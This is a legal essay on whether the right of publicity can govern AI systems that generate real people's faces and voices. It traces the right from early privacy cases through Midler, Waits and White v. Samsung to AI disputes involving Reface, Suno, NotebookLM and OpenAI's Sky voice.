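# Can the Right of Publicity Govern AI Systems That Generate Real People's Likenesses?

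## What the right of publicity protects and who is involved when AI copies a person

The right of publicity is a person's legal right to control certain uses of their identity, mostly commercial ones. Identity here means whatever lets others recognise that person, such as a name, a face, a voice, or a distinctive combination of traits. In the United States, state law governs the right. *The First Amendment and the Right(s) of Publicity* (Post and Rothman, 2020) classifies it as a tort, a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue. Judges and legislatures developed it from the older right of privacy, and many of its best-known cases concern advertising. For instance, the singer Bette Midler sued Ford over a television commercial in which another singer imitated her.

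Generative AI models are programs that learn from large collections of examples how to make new text, pictures, sound or video. Many can produce a digital replica, which is a realistic, computer-made voice or image that is readily identifiable as a particular person, who did not actually perform or appear that way. Some replicas are made with the person's approval. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how the country singer Randy Travis, whose speech was damaged by a stroke, used AI to release his first new song in over a decade. It also describes fraudsters who copied the faces and voices of a financial firm's chief executive and staff and stole $25.6 million.

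The right of publicity developed largely around advertising, and it is unclear whether it can govern AI systems that will generate almost anyone's face or voice for almost any purpose. If it can, courts must still decide who is liable for the result, whether the company that trained the model, the business that runs the app, the person who asked for the likeness, or the site that spread it.

### The elements of a claim

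Under California's judge-made version of the right, a plaintiff must prove four things, which the *California* page of Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity sets out:

1. The defendant used the plaintiff's identity.
2. The defendant gained an advantage from it, "commercially or otherwise".
3. The plaintiff did not consent.
4. The use caused an injury.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, in *The Right of Publicity in the AI Age* (2023), gives the same four as the usual American pattern.

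The second element, the defendant's advantage, causes the most trouble. The advantage is plain in an advertisement, but the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, requires only that someone take another's name or likeness for "his own use or benefit". Post and Rothman point out that those words, read literally, cover biographers, historians, newspapers and credit-reporting agencies. Several states therefore also require that the use serve advertising or trade, or that the plaintiff's identity have market value.

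Consent usually comes from a contract, which can be very broad. Some performers permanently sign away the use of their name and likeness. Injury can mean a lost fee and, in many states, distress.

California also has a statute, more exact and in most respects narrower, that plaintiffs can use alongside the judge-made claim. *Civil Code section 3344*, as Public.Law prints it, applies to anyone who "knowingly" uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products or to advertise or sell something. The judge-made claim is not limited to a fixed list of attributes. A plaintiff who wins under the statute recovers $750 or the actual damages, whichever is greater, plus any profits the defendant made from the use. The court may add punitive damages, and the losing side pays the winner's legal fees. Uses in news, public affairs, sports broadcasts and political campaigns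 need no consent.

A lawsuit over the face-swapping app Reface shows how a plaintiff can apply these requirements to AI. Reface lets users put their own faces onto pictures and clips of well-known people. Kyland Young, a cast member of *Big Brother*, found himself in its catalogue and sued its developer, NeoCortext, under the California statute in April 2023. According to Quinn Emanuel, Young argued that the free version's watermarked images of him were teaser advertisements for the paid subscription. To show that the company acted knowingly, he alleged that it had programmed the app to scrape and index clips of him. He had not given permission or been paid. In September 2023 the district court refused to dismiss the claim, without deciding whether the company was liable, and NeoCortext appealed.

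Someone with the same complaint in another state might have a weaker claim, or none. New Jersey's right began in the courts, which have recognised it since at least 1907, according to Practical Law's *Right of Publicity Laws* (2024). Alaska, Kansas, Maryland and North Carolina had neither a statute nor a judge-made right of publicity when the U.S. Copyright Office surveyed the field in July 2024. Quinn Emanuel counts about 36 states that recognise the right, while Crowell & Moring's *AI and the Right of Publicity* (2023) counts about 38, of which 25 have statutes. The totals probably differ partly because some states protect much the same interest under the name of privacy. States also disagree about whether the use must be commercial and whether the right outlives the person.

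### Neighbouring claims

Several other bodies of law can apply to the same fake, and people often confuse them with the right of publicity.

Copyright protects works such as songs, photographs and recordings, but not the identity of the person in them. Trademark law protects signs that identify the business a product comes from, and a performer who sues under it for false endorsement must show commercial use and a likelihood of confusion. Defamation law covers false statements that damage a reputation, so a singer may have no claim over a cloned voice singing an innocuous song. Data protection law, such as the European Union's GDPR, regulates how organisations collect, store and use information about identifiable people, whether or not they publish it.

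Performers combine these tools where they can. Rothman notes press reports that the actor Matthew McConaughey registered eight trademarks to try to block AI uses of his voice and likeness.

The song "Heart on My Sleeve" shows why the boundary between copyright and publicity rights matters. An anonymous songwriter released it in April 2023 with AI-made imitations of the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, and it drew more than fifteen million views on social media. Geddes (2024), in *AI Liability for Intellectual Property Harms*, explains that copyright was a poor fit because the songwriter had written the melody and lyrics himself, and copyright in a sound recording does not extend to deliberate imitations of it. The two artists' strongest claim was under their publicity rights, but the quick removal procedure in federal copyright law does not cover publicity claims, and a state lawsuit is slow.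 Universal Music Group reportedly got the song taken down by citing its unauthorised sample of a producer tag, the short audio signature that a producer puts on a track.

### How a model comes to produce a real person

*Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) explains how image models reproduce a person's likeness. The developer trains the model on a very large number of pictures with text labels, and the model learns which arrangements of pixels go with which words. If the collection has only scattered pictures of any one person, the faces blend, and the model tends to produce average or indistinct people. If it has enough pictures of one person labeled with that person's name, a user only needs to include the name in the prompt, the written request, to get a new picture of that person in a setting the user chooses.

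The older "deepfake" technique fitted a face onto existing footage, whereas a current model can rebuild the face from patterns it has learned and needs no original scene to alter. Learning from data also makes public figures the easiest targets, because labelled photographs of them are plentiful in public datasets. A developer may therefore build a model that can depict thousands of celebrities without intending to.

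If a person appears too rarely or not at all in a model's training data, users can add them later through fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a small, chosen set of examples. Bariach and colleagues describe two techniques, Google's DreamBooth and Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA), that let people teach an existing image model a new face from a few uploaded samples. Hobbyists share the resulting models, and Civitai, a website for customised models, has sorted them with tags that include "Celebrity".

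A user can also supply the likeness when generating an image. Some tools transfer a face from one photograph into another picture. With "inpainting", the user marks part of an existing photograph and describes what should be there, and the model fills the marked area to match its surroundings. These tools can work even if the person in the photograph never appeared in any training set.

AI systems copy voices in similar ways. Geddes presumes that the maker of "Heart on My Sleeve" trained a model on the two artists' recordings. Voice-cloning services let a customer upload a clip and type the words to be spoken.

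How a person's identity enters an AI system matters in a lawsuit because it shows who put it there. If the model learned a singer's face in training, the developer had the pictures and the user only typed a name. If a user uploads a neighbour's photograph, the developer may never have had any information about the neighbour.

### From developer to platform

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) divides the making of an AI output into a "supply chain" of eight stages to find where people make choices with legal consequences. The chain runs from the original creative works, through datasets, training and fine-tuning, to the release of a product, the user's request and later adjustments to the system. For likenesses, four kinds of actor make most of those choices.

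The model developer trains the model and releases it or sells access to it. The app operator offers the public a product built on a model. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, but a small firm can build an app on a model it could not have afforded to train. The user asks for the likeness and decides what to do with it. The platform hosts or spreads what users upload, and it may have no connection to the AI system.

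In practice, these roles overlap. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model on one actress and posts it for download is doing a developer's work on a small scale. A developer's control also depends on how it releases the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can block a request or adjust the model later. Once it publishes the model for download, others can modify their copies and run them on their own machines.

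Products also differ in purpose. A general-purpose model can produce likenesses of real people, but it has many other uses, such as drawing logos and landscapes. A dedicated replica tool is designed or marketed mainly to imitate particular real people. Reface, which has a searchable catalogue of famous faces, is close to a pure example.

The platform is also involved because making a replica and spreading it are separate acts. Bariach and colleagues argue that most of the harm comes from distribution, since the person who generates a fake at least knows it is fake.

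### Four test cases

Four invented cases, each with a close counterpart in real life, put different parts of the law under strain.

**Case A: the singer's advertisement.** A drinks company wants a famous singer's endorsement without paying for it. An employee uploads her recordings to a voice-cloning app, types a script and runs the result as an advertisement on a video platform. In 2023, Tom Hanks complained about a dental-plan advertisement that used an AI version of him. This case is the closest of the four to Midler's dispute with Ford, but Ford had to hire a singer, while the drinks company needed only an app. The app's operator may have earned a subscription fee from the job.

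**Case B: the satirical senator.** A user asks a general-purpose video model for a clip of a sitting senator auctioning her vote from a podium, then posts it on a social network as a joke. The clip is realistic enough that some people will take it for news footage. The user sells nothing. The clip is about an elected official's conduct in office, where American law protects speech most strongly. Political campaigns already use AI-generated likenesses seriously. The U.S. Copyright Office cites an advertisement with AI-made images of Donald Trump alongside the health official Anthony Fauci.

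**Case C: the private photograph.** A man uploads a holiday photograph of an adult former colleague to an app that turns it into a sexual image, then sends the result to people they both know. She has never sold the use of her face, no advertiser would have paid for it, and he makes no money from the image. Such cases far outnumber the celebrity disputes. Researchers cited by the U.S. Copyright Office concluded in 2023 that explicit material made up 98% of deepfake videos online and that 99% of the people depicted were women.

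**Case D: the familiar narrator.** A company sells an AI narration service with a stock male voice. The company says it recorded a paid actor who agreed to the use. Nobody typed a broadcaster's name into a prompt, and the product does not mention one. Yet many listeners, and a well-known radio host himself, are sure that the voice is his.

A very similar dispute is before a California court. In *Greene v. Google* (2026), David Greene, a former host of the NPR programme *Morning Edition*, alleges that Google copied his voice, cadence and persona for NotebookLM, a product that can turn a user's documents into a podcast-style conversation. Android Authority's *NotebookLM under fire* (2026) reports that Google calls the suit "baseless" and says the voice belongs to a paid actor. Google moved the case to federal court and argued that copyright law alone governed the claims. The federal judge disagreed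 because the claims concern Greene's personal attributes, and sent the case back to the state court, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *BSF Team Secures Early Victory for David Greene in AI Voice Lawsuit*, a notice from Greene's own lawyers. If Google did use an actor's voice, Greene will have to rely on the resemblance that listeners hear and any evidence he can find that Google wanted it.

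## How a privacy claim became a property right

Before 1890, no court in England or the United States had recognised a right of privacy by that name. Someone who wanted to stop the publication of a portrait or a private letter had to show that the publisher had taken property, broken a contract or betrayed a confidence. In *The Right to Privacy* (1890), Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, two Boston lawyers, proposed a broader claim. The right of publicity later split off from that claim, so American law treats a face both as part of a person and as something a company can buy.

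### The right to be let alone

Warren and Brandeis were responding to newspaper gossip and to a new kind of camera. When a portrait required a sitting, the photographer and the customer had an agreement, and a court could read into it a promise not to sell extra prints. An English court did so in 1888, after a photographer sold a woman's portrait to a stationer for Christmas cards. The newer cameras could photograph strangers without their agreement, so there was no contract to enforce.

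The two lawyers then looked again at the old property cases. In their example, a man writes to his son that he did not dine with his wife on a certain day. A court would stop an outsider from publishing either the letter or the bare fact. The fact has no literary or market value, so the court could hardly be protecting a literary product. Warren and Brandeis concluded that the real principle was "that of an inviolate personality", and that it covered a person's appearance as well as his letters. They rejected the idea that the law was rewarding effort, since behaving decently in business and at home can take more effort than painting a picture.

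The right proposed in "The Right to Privacy" did not cover matters of public interest, and a candidate for office had to accept more scrutiny than a private citizen. It ended when the person consented to publication. The remedy was compensation for hurt feelings and, in a few cases, an injunction (a court order to stop).

### Two advertisements, two answers

The question reached a state's highest court in a case over Abigail Roberson's portrait. Without asking her, a milling company had circulated about 25,000 prints of it under the words "Flour of the Family". She said that people who recognised her had jeered at her, and that the shock had confined her to bed. She asked for an injunction and $15,000 in damages.

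Roberson lost by four votes to three in the New York Court of Appeals (*Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co.*, 1902). Chief Judge Parker found no precedent for her claim and worried that if the law protected a portrait, it would also have to protect people from written descriptions, remarks about their looks and even spoken insults. He also could not see how a judge would separate public people from private ones. He added that a legislature could simply forbid the use of people's pictures in advertising.

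In 1903, New York's legislature made it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. The statute, now sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law, also let the person sue. New York still has this statutory right (Spears, 2008).

Georgia's judges went further without waiting for a statute. Paolo Pavesich, an artist, had found his photograph in an Atlanta newspaper advertisement, next to one of a sickly, badly dressed man. The caption had Pavesich praising the life insurance he had bought and the other man regretting having none, but Pavesich had no such policy. In *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co* (1905), the Supreme Court of Georgia unanimously let him sue for both libel and invasion of privacy. The court derived the right to privacy from personal liberty, which in its view includes choosing when to appear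 before the public. An advertiser who uses a man's face takes that choice away and leaves him "under the control of another". The court also held that such an advertisement expresses no opinion, so freedom of the press does not protect it.

The Georgia opinion already contained the idea of property. It quotes at length from Judge Gray's dissent in Roberson's case, where he argued that if her face had a value, the value belonged to her. Gray and the Georgia judges treated dignity and commercial value as reasons for the same claim.

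### The chewing-gum case

By the middle of the century, privacy law did not give entertainers and the companies that employed them the protection they wanted. Nimmer (1954), a lawyer for Paramount Pictures, described the problem in *The Right of Publicity*. Many courts held that celebrities had given up their privacy by becoming famous. One such court let the brewer Pabst put a well-known football player on a calendar. Most states also required the use to be offensive, which an actor who only wanted a fee could not honestly claim.

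Even a winning plaintiff might get almost nothing. A performer known as "Bronco Charlie" sued after Madison Square Garden put his name and picture in a programme for bicycle races. He admitted that it had not humiliated him, and the court awarded him six cents.

The right to privacy was also personal, so nobody could transfer it. A film actress could let a swimsuit company use her picture, but the company gained only her promise not to sue. It had no privacy claim against a competitor that used her picture too.

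The new right arose from that last difficulty. Haelan Laboratories, a gum manufacturer, paid baseball players for the exclusive use of their photographs for a stated term. Its rival Topps used photographs of some of the same players. Topps argued that Haelan had bought only the players' promises not to sue, which gave Haelan no rights against anyone else.

Existing law supported part of Haelan's claim, because knowingly persuading a player to break his contract was already a civil wrong. But an independent company, Russell Publishing, had signed some of the players and passed its contracts to Topps, so Topps had not induced those breaches. To win on those contracts, Haelan needed a right it could enforce against third parties as well as the players who had signed with it.

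In *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.* (1953), the Second Circuit majority, applying what it took to be New York law, held that a person has a right in the "publicity value" of his photograph, separate from privacy, and can grant it exclusively to someone else. Judge Jerome Frank named it the "right of publicity". He observed that actors and ballplayers were far from wounded by seeing themselves in advertisements but would feel badly deprived if they were no longer paid for them, and that the right would usually earn them nothing unless they could sell exclusivity. He thought it didn't matter whether the right was called property, since to him the word meant only that courts would enforce a claim worth money. Marlan places Frank among the leading legal realists, who distrusted legal labels. Chief Judge Swan joined only the part of the opinion about inducing players to break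 their contracts.

The ruling benefited a gum company, Haelan, which could now block uses that the players themselves had in some instances agreed to.

A year later, Nimmer proposed a theory of the right in which its content followed from the clear economic value of publicity and the failure of older doctrines to protect that value. He had moved so far from "inviolate personality" that he listed the failure to protect the film dog Lassie among the shortcomings of privacy law.

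### Two claims over one photograph

The older privacy claim survived. In 1960 the torts scholar William Prosser sorted the privacy cases into four wrongs. *Privacy and the First Amendment*, an encyclopedia entry, lists them as intrusion into someone's private affairs, disclosure of embarrassing private facts, publicity that puts a person in a false light, and appropriation of a name or likeness for the defendant's advantage. The *Restatement* later adopted his scheme. *Prosser's Mixed Legacy* (Richards and Solove, 2010) credits him with bringing order to the field but argues that his narrow categories also stunted it.

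A single unauthorised advertisement could now support both a privacy claim for appropriation and a publicity claim for lost commercial value. Quinn Emanuel describes the first as a personal right to be left alone and the second as a business right to control one's identity in commerce. California's section 3344, enacted in 1971, combines the two. It provides a minimum award, which helps people whose likenesses have no market price, and an award of the defendant's profits, which suits people with commercially valuable likenesses.

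### What changed when the claim became property

A privacy right lets a person refuse a use of their likeness, or promise one particular user not to sue. The owner of a property right can also license it, permitting certain uses while keeping ownership, or assign it, transferring ownership to someone who can then sue outsiders. As an example of the money involved, Mundy-Jackson's *How the Right of Publicity, Privacy, and Personhood Should Guide Judicial Skepticism* (2026) cites the basketball player LeBron James's lifetime deal with Nike, worth a reported $1 billion, about twice his career earnings from playing.

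The measure of damages also changed. Courts enforcing a privacy right base damages on the distress the use caused. Under a property theory, they base damages on what permission would have cost, so a celebrity who commands high fees can recover far more than an unknown person, even if only the unknown person was distressed.

The right was slower to become inheritable. Privacy claims usually die with the person, because the dead have no feelings to injure. In 1895, New York's highest court refused to let a man block a statue of his late aunt, a philanthropist, because any right of privacy she had ended at her death. But a valuable asset normally passes to heirs, and Georgia's Supreme Court accepted that reasoning in a 1982 case about Martin Luther King Jr. Ohio's courts refused to recognise a right after death, and the legislature then created one that lasts sixty years. In 2023, Quinn Emanuel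 counted about 25 states that recognised some form of right after death.

Courts have never treated the right of publicity as property in every respect. Mundy-Jackson, drawing on the legal scholar Jennifer Rothman, reports that no court has allowed creditors to take someone's publicity right in bankruptcy. The estate of Ronald Goldman tried to obtain O.J. Simpson's publicity right. In divorces, courts have at most counted a celebrity's expected future earnings, without dividing the right itself.

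### Was the break a mistake?

In her 2018 history of the right, Rothman argues that privacy law had protected famous people's commercial interests long before 1953, and that lawyers later exaggerated its failures to justify a separate, transferable right. The early cases give her considerable support. Thomas Edison was already famous when he won a 1907 New Jersey case over a painkiller sold under his name. In *Pavesich*, the Georgia court held that permission for one use does not license every other use, and it declined to rule that public figures lose control of their pictures. Nimmer's own article mentions an actress who won under New York's privacy statute in 1920 and a professional dancer who received $300 when a shoe advertiser used his photograph. Still, Bronco Charlie's six-cent award and the ban on transfers were real obstacles to anyone trying to sell an endorsement.

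Rothman's deeper objection is to the transfer itself. If a person sells the whole right, the new owner can use it against them. Mundy-Jackson relays her example that if the body that runs college sport owned athletes' publicity rights outright, it could stop them from appearing in commercials as themselves. Models and reality-television contestants already sign away these rights, often permanently, and parents have signed away their children's. Rothman argues that such transfers burden fundamental rights, turn personhood into a commodity, and are economically inefficient.

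Defenders of the property view reply that the market for likenesses depends on being able to transfer the right. J. Thomas McCarthy and Roger Schechter, who wrote the leading treatise, maintain that nobody has seriously questioned whether the right is freely assignable. Georgia's Supreme Court said in the King case that without assignability, a celebrity could hardly make full commercial use of a name and likeness. An advertiser will pay little for a face that its competitors can also use, and a television producer cannot let a contestant withdraw permission halfway through a series.

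These arguments justify exclusive licences better than they justify permanent sales. Haelan's own contracts ran for a stated term. Copyright is a useful comparison because American authors can generally take back rights 35 years after transferring them, and Mundy-Jackson points out that the market for copyrights has survived. He also cites college sport, where a market worth up to an estimated $1 billion appeared once athletes could sell their own endorsements. That example is weaker because the athletes had also faced rules against outside pay.

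Generative AI makes the permanent sale of an actor's publicity rights more serious. The buyer could once reuse existing photographs and footage, or hire a lookalike. With a model, the buyer can produce new performances indefinitely, including ones the actor would have refused. *America's Got Talent* contestants already sign releases that cover media not yet invented. Mundy-Jackson concludes that courts should refuse to enforce perpetual licences for deepfakes unless a legislature tells them otherwise.

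### Four reasons for the right

Nimmer considers it a basic principle that people are entitled to the fruits of their work unless an important public policy outweighs the claim. He adds that a valuable public image usually takes years of effort, skill and money to build. An advertiser who uses that image without paying therefore takes what someone else has earned.

The second premise is weaker. In a 1993 critique on which Mundy-Jackson relies, Michael Madow argued that the media and the public also help create a celebrity's image, so the celebrity has no obvious claim to all of its value. People also do not always have a right to collect the value they create. For example, a restaurant that makes a street fashionable cannot charge the neighbouring shops for the benefit.

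The incentive argument assumes that people will invest less in their talents if others can take the proceeds. Control over one's identity raises the expected reward, and the public supposedly gains more from the additional performances than it loses from the restriction. In *Zacchini*, a 1977 case about a human cannonball, the US Supreme Court compared this incentive to the one behind patents and copyright.

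But performers already earn salaries, ticket income and royalties. James's contract with Nike shows that endorsements can pay better than playing, but he probably would have practised just as much without it. A right that lasts for decades after death probably adds even less encouragement.

Under the reasoning in *Pavesich*, personal autonomy includes the freedom to decide when to appear in public and for what purpose. Because others recognise people by their faces and voices, someone who uses those features without consent makes those people serve a purpose they did not choose. This wrongs them even if they lose no money.

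Chief Judge Parker had recognised three years earlier that autonomy alone sets no limit on the claim, since biographers, reporters and gossiping neighbours also present people in ways they did not choose. The Georgia judges could limit liability to advertising because they did not regard it as expression. That reasoning does not help with Case B, where the senator's likeness is part of a political joke.

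One rationale for the right of publicity is protection against deception. Consumers may assume that a celebrity shown in an advertisement endorses the product. If the celebrity doesn't, consumers may buy the product for a false reason, and the celebrity's reputation may suffer when it disappoints them.

Preventing deception can justify a right only against uses that mislead people. Nimmer observed that a portrait can draw attention to an advertisement without suggesting that the person endorses anything. Trademark law already covers false endorsement, so preventing deception cannot explain why a separate, broader right should exist.

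### Celebrities and private people

For the singer in Case A, whose cloned voice sells a drink, all four reasons carry some weight. The labour argument is stronger than it was for the ballplayers, because the app works from recordings that she made by singing. The incentive argument is also stronger, because a voice clone can sing and a producer may use one instead of hiring her, whereas a photograph in a packet of gum could not replace a ballplayer in a game. Deception matters if listeners think she took part, and much less if the advertisement clearly labels the voice as synthetic. Even with a label, she could still object that she never agreed to promote the drink.

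A private person has to rely mainly on autonomy. Roberson and Pavesich were not celebrities, but they could still object to being used to sell flour and insurance. The former colleague in Case C has built no market for her face, and there is no need to encourage her to build one. Deception is part of the harm if the recipients believe the sexual image is real, but labeling it fake would not undo the humiliation. Her complaint is close to the one Warren and Brandeis had in mind, and damages based on market value would leave it almost entirely unaddressed. Bronco Charlie got six cents because the use had not hurt him, and she might get as little because nobody would have paid for her picture.

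## When an imitation counts as a person's identity

Roberson, Pavesich and the ballplayers in the chewing-gum case all complained about the use of their pictures. The radio host in Case D has no picture, no use of his name and no recording that the company admits to using. His only evidence is that listeners are sure they hear him. From the 1970s onwards, American judges came to accept that a company can take a person's identity without using the person's actual face, name or voice, but they disagreed about how far that principle extends.

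### From the face to whatever points to it

In *Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (1974), the tobacco company had made a television commercial for Winston cigarettes from a photograph of a motor race that included the driver Lothar Motschenbacher in his car. It changed the car's number from 11 to 71 and added a spoiler with the word "Winston" on it. Nobody could make out the driver's face, so the trial judge ruled against him. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed. The company had left the car's distinctive white pinstripes in place, and some viewers had recognised them and inferred that Motschenbacher was driving. The pinstripes, however, only helped viewers recognise a man who really was in the photograph.

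In *Carson v. Here's Johnny Portable Toilets* (1983), two of the three judges on another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that a business had appropriated Johnny Carson's identity by using a phrase associated with him. A Michigan businessman rented out "Here's Johnny" portable toilets, named after the words an announcer had used to introduce Carson on *The Tonight Show* since 1962. He admitted that he chose the phrase because people associated it with Carson. The majority added that a "John William Carson Portable Toilet" would have been lawful, even though it used his real name, because it would not have traded on his celebrity. Judge Kennedy dissented, objecting that the majority had let Carson own a common phrase that another man spoke.

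A year later, in *Onassis v. Christian Dior* (1984), a New York trial judge considered an advertisement that showed a wedding party. One guest was Barbara Reynolds, a secretary who looked strikingly like Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis and worked for a look-alike agency. New York's statute covered only a person's "name, portrait or picture", and the picture was of Reynolds. The judge nevertheless held that a photograph of a look-alike counts as a picture of the celebrity if viewers are meant to take it that way. The ruling let Reynolds keep earning money from the resemblance at parties, on television and in plays, but not in advertisements.

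### Hired voices

Courts were slower to protect voices. In 1970 the Ninth Circuit rejected Nancy Sinatra's claim over a tyre commercial in which other singers imitated her hit "These Boots Are Made for Walkin'". She argued that the public identified her with the song, but the judges thought protecting her would interfere with the copyright owner's right to license it.

Bette Midler succeeded in the same court in 1988. Ford's advertising agency had a licence for the song "Do You Want to Dance" and wanted her to sing it. After her manager refused, the agency hired one of Midler's former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The judges said California's section 3344 did not help Midler because the voice in the commercial was the other singer's, and "likeness" in the statute meant a visual image. But they allowed her claim under judge-made law. Locke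 Lord's *Death By A Thousand Cuts* (2023) quotes their view that a voice is "as distinctive and personal as a face".

The Midler judges held that a seller may not deliberately imitate the distinctive voice of a widely known professional singer to sell a product. They did not hold that every vocal imitation in an advertisement was unlawful. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), an agency making a radio commercial for Doritos hired a musician who had perfected an imitation of Tom Waits's gravelly singing. Waits was known for refusing to do commercials, and the agency's lawyer had warned of the risk. The jury awarded Waits $375,000 for the misuse of his voice and $2 million in punitive damages.

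The Ninth Circuit approved the trial judge's definitions. A voice is distinctive if its qualities set it apart from other singers' voices, and widely known if a large number of people across a fairly large area know it. The jurors also had to find that people familiar with Waits's voice believed he was performing, not just that the commercial reminded them of him.

Courts elsewhere have begun to protect voices too. On 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court considered a case in which someone had used an AI clone of a well-known anime actor's voice in more than 180 TikTok videos. *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) reports that the actor lost because the videos were already gone, but that the court said exploiting a voice's commercial appeal without permission can infringe publicity rights.

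### The robot in the evening gown

The Ninth Circuit went furthest in *White v. Samsung* (1992). Samsung ran a series of humorous advertisements set in the future. One showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*, where Vanna White turned the letters. Samsung had not asked White's permission or paid her.

The court agreed with Samsung that a robot with mechanical features was not White's "likeness" under section 3344, but it allowed her claim under judge-made law to go to a jury. The majority reasoned that the wig, the gown and the board meant little separately but together left little doubt about whom the advertisement depicted. If the law protected only a fixed list of attributes, advertisers would find others to use. White eventually won $403,000.

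In 1993 the Ninth Circuit denied Samsung's request for a rehearing by the full court, and Judge Alex Kozinski wrote a dissent that critics of the right still rely on. He argued that the court had given celebrities control over anything that reminds the public of them. Copyright leaves ideas free for others to use, permits fair use and eventually expires, but he saw no comparable limits on the new right. He also thought it interfered with the balance set by copyright law. The producers of *Wheel of Fortune* owned the show, but their permission to evoke it in an advertisement would now be worth less, because White could still object if the advertisement brought her to mind.

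Kozinski's objection is strongest on the facts of *White*, since much of what viewers recognised was White's job. Almost anyone in a gown and a wig beside that board would have brought her to mind. The objection is weaker against *Midler* and *Waits*, where listeners thought a particular person was performing. The Ninth Circuit nonetheless continued to read identity broadly. In *Newcombe v. Adolf Coors Co.* (1998), it let a baseball pitcher take his claim to a jury because fans could recognise him from his stance.

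### Identity and style

The *Waits* instructions provide a workable line between identity and style. Suppose someone asks a music generator for a song in the manner of Waits, and it returns a clanking junkyard rhythm with lyrics about drifters in cheap hotels. Waits did not invent these elements and has no exclusive right to them, so the song imitates only his style. If the generator adds a voice that his listeners take to be his, the song also imitates his identity. A rough voice that only reminds them of him is an imitation of style.

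This line is hard to apply to singing, because a growl is partly a style that other blues singers share and partly the sound of one man's voice. Locke Lord suggests that a singer's persona probably includes "musical style" as well as voice. That goes further than *Waits*, where Waits's own lawyer accepted that style was free for others to use. The broader view would also help visual artists such as Greg Rutkowski. Locke Lord reports that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion have asked for his style twenty times as often as Picasso's. A picture of a dragon in his style does not identify him as his face or voice would, though using his name in the request raises a separate issue.

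That issue is central to a proposed class action in Massachusetts against Suno, an AI music generator. The singer Jason Isbell and other musicians allege that users can type an artist's name and get songs that evoke that artist. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*, the musicians claim the right to stop others from commercially exploiting their names and identities, but not ownership of any genre or style. Klein (2026) reports in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* that Suno argues that using an artist's name to describe a style is protected speech. The company also says that its system replaces artists' names with descriptions of genres.

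The two sides' positions overlap more than they may seem to. If Suno turns "Jason Isbell" into a description of Americana music and returns a stranger's voice, the song copies only a style, and Isbell's claim must rest on Suno's use of his name. But if listeners take the voice for Isbell's, Suno cannot defend against a claim under *Midler* by calling the result a genre. On 25 November 2026 the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss, but only because the musicians had just amended their complaint, adding sixteen more acts. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) lists The Chicks among them. The court has not yet decided when an imitation goes beyond style.

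### The voice in NotebookLM

Unlike Suno's users, the users in David Greene's case against Google do not type a person's name. In his *Complaint* (2026), the former NPR host says that journalists and listeners told him about the male voice in NotebookLM's generated podcasts, which he calls "Charlie". Some had heard it in Spotify's end-of-year summaries, for which Google supplied the same two voices. Greene alleges that Google copied recordings of him to train the system. He also alleges that, whatever the technical method, Google deliberately made Charlie so similar to him that ordinary listeners mistook the voice for his. Google says that it used a paid actor.

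Two reviews that Greene cites show how identity and style can mix in a speaking voice. A writer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, thought the voice "sounded eerily like" Greene, which supports a claim to identity. A reviewer for a travel-technology site heard only the flow and cadence of a typical NPR explainer, a house style that dozens of presenters share and that Google is free to imitate.

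Greene also commissioned a forensic software company to compare the voices. On a scale from -100% to 100%, the company reported a "confidence rating" of 53 to 60% that Google had trained the system on his voice. It regards anything above 50% as relatively strong evidence that two samples come from the same speaker. It also found little or no similarity between Charlie and other NPR hosts, which suggests that the match does not come merely from a shared public-radio style. The company's chief executive was confident that Google had trained the model on Greene.

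These figures are easy to misread. Speaker-recognition software typically turns each recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice. It can then compare two lists, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and -1 if they are opposite. The company used this measure for the other NPR hosts, and the scale suggests that it used the same measure for Greene. If so, a score of 0.6 means that the two voices are fairly alike by one company's measure, not that there is a 60% chance that Google used his recordings.

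The comparison also cannot show why the voices are alike. A model trained on Greene and a model trained on an actor who naturally sounds like him could get the same score. The most useful missing comparison is between Charlie and the actor. If Charlie matches the actor's ordinary speech much more closely than Greene's, Google's account becomes far more plausible. Even then, Greene could argue that Google chose or directed the actor because of the resemblance. But his complaint does not allege that Google hired an actor. He infers from his fame, the similarity of the voices and the audio available to Google that the company processed recordings of his own voice.

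### The "Sky" voice

OpenAI faced a similar accusation in May 2024, after it demonstrated a new version of ChatGPT with a voice called Sky. Many listeners thought it sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI companion in the 2013 film *Her*. Johansson said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked her the previous September to voice ChatGPT, that she had declined, and that he had approached her agent again two days before the demonstration. On the day of the demonstration, Altman posted the single word "her". OpenAI withdrew Sky about a week later. It said that it had cast another actress as Sky before contacting Johansson and had never meant the voice to imitate Johansson's.

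Researchers at Arizona State University, in an analysis for NPR, compared Sky with the voices of about 600 actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the others, which leaves about a dozen at least as close. The software often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as even closer. The pool was much larger than the one Greene's experts used, and the result shows how often a strong resemblance can arise by chance.

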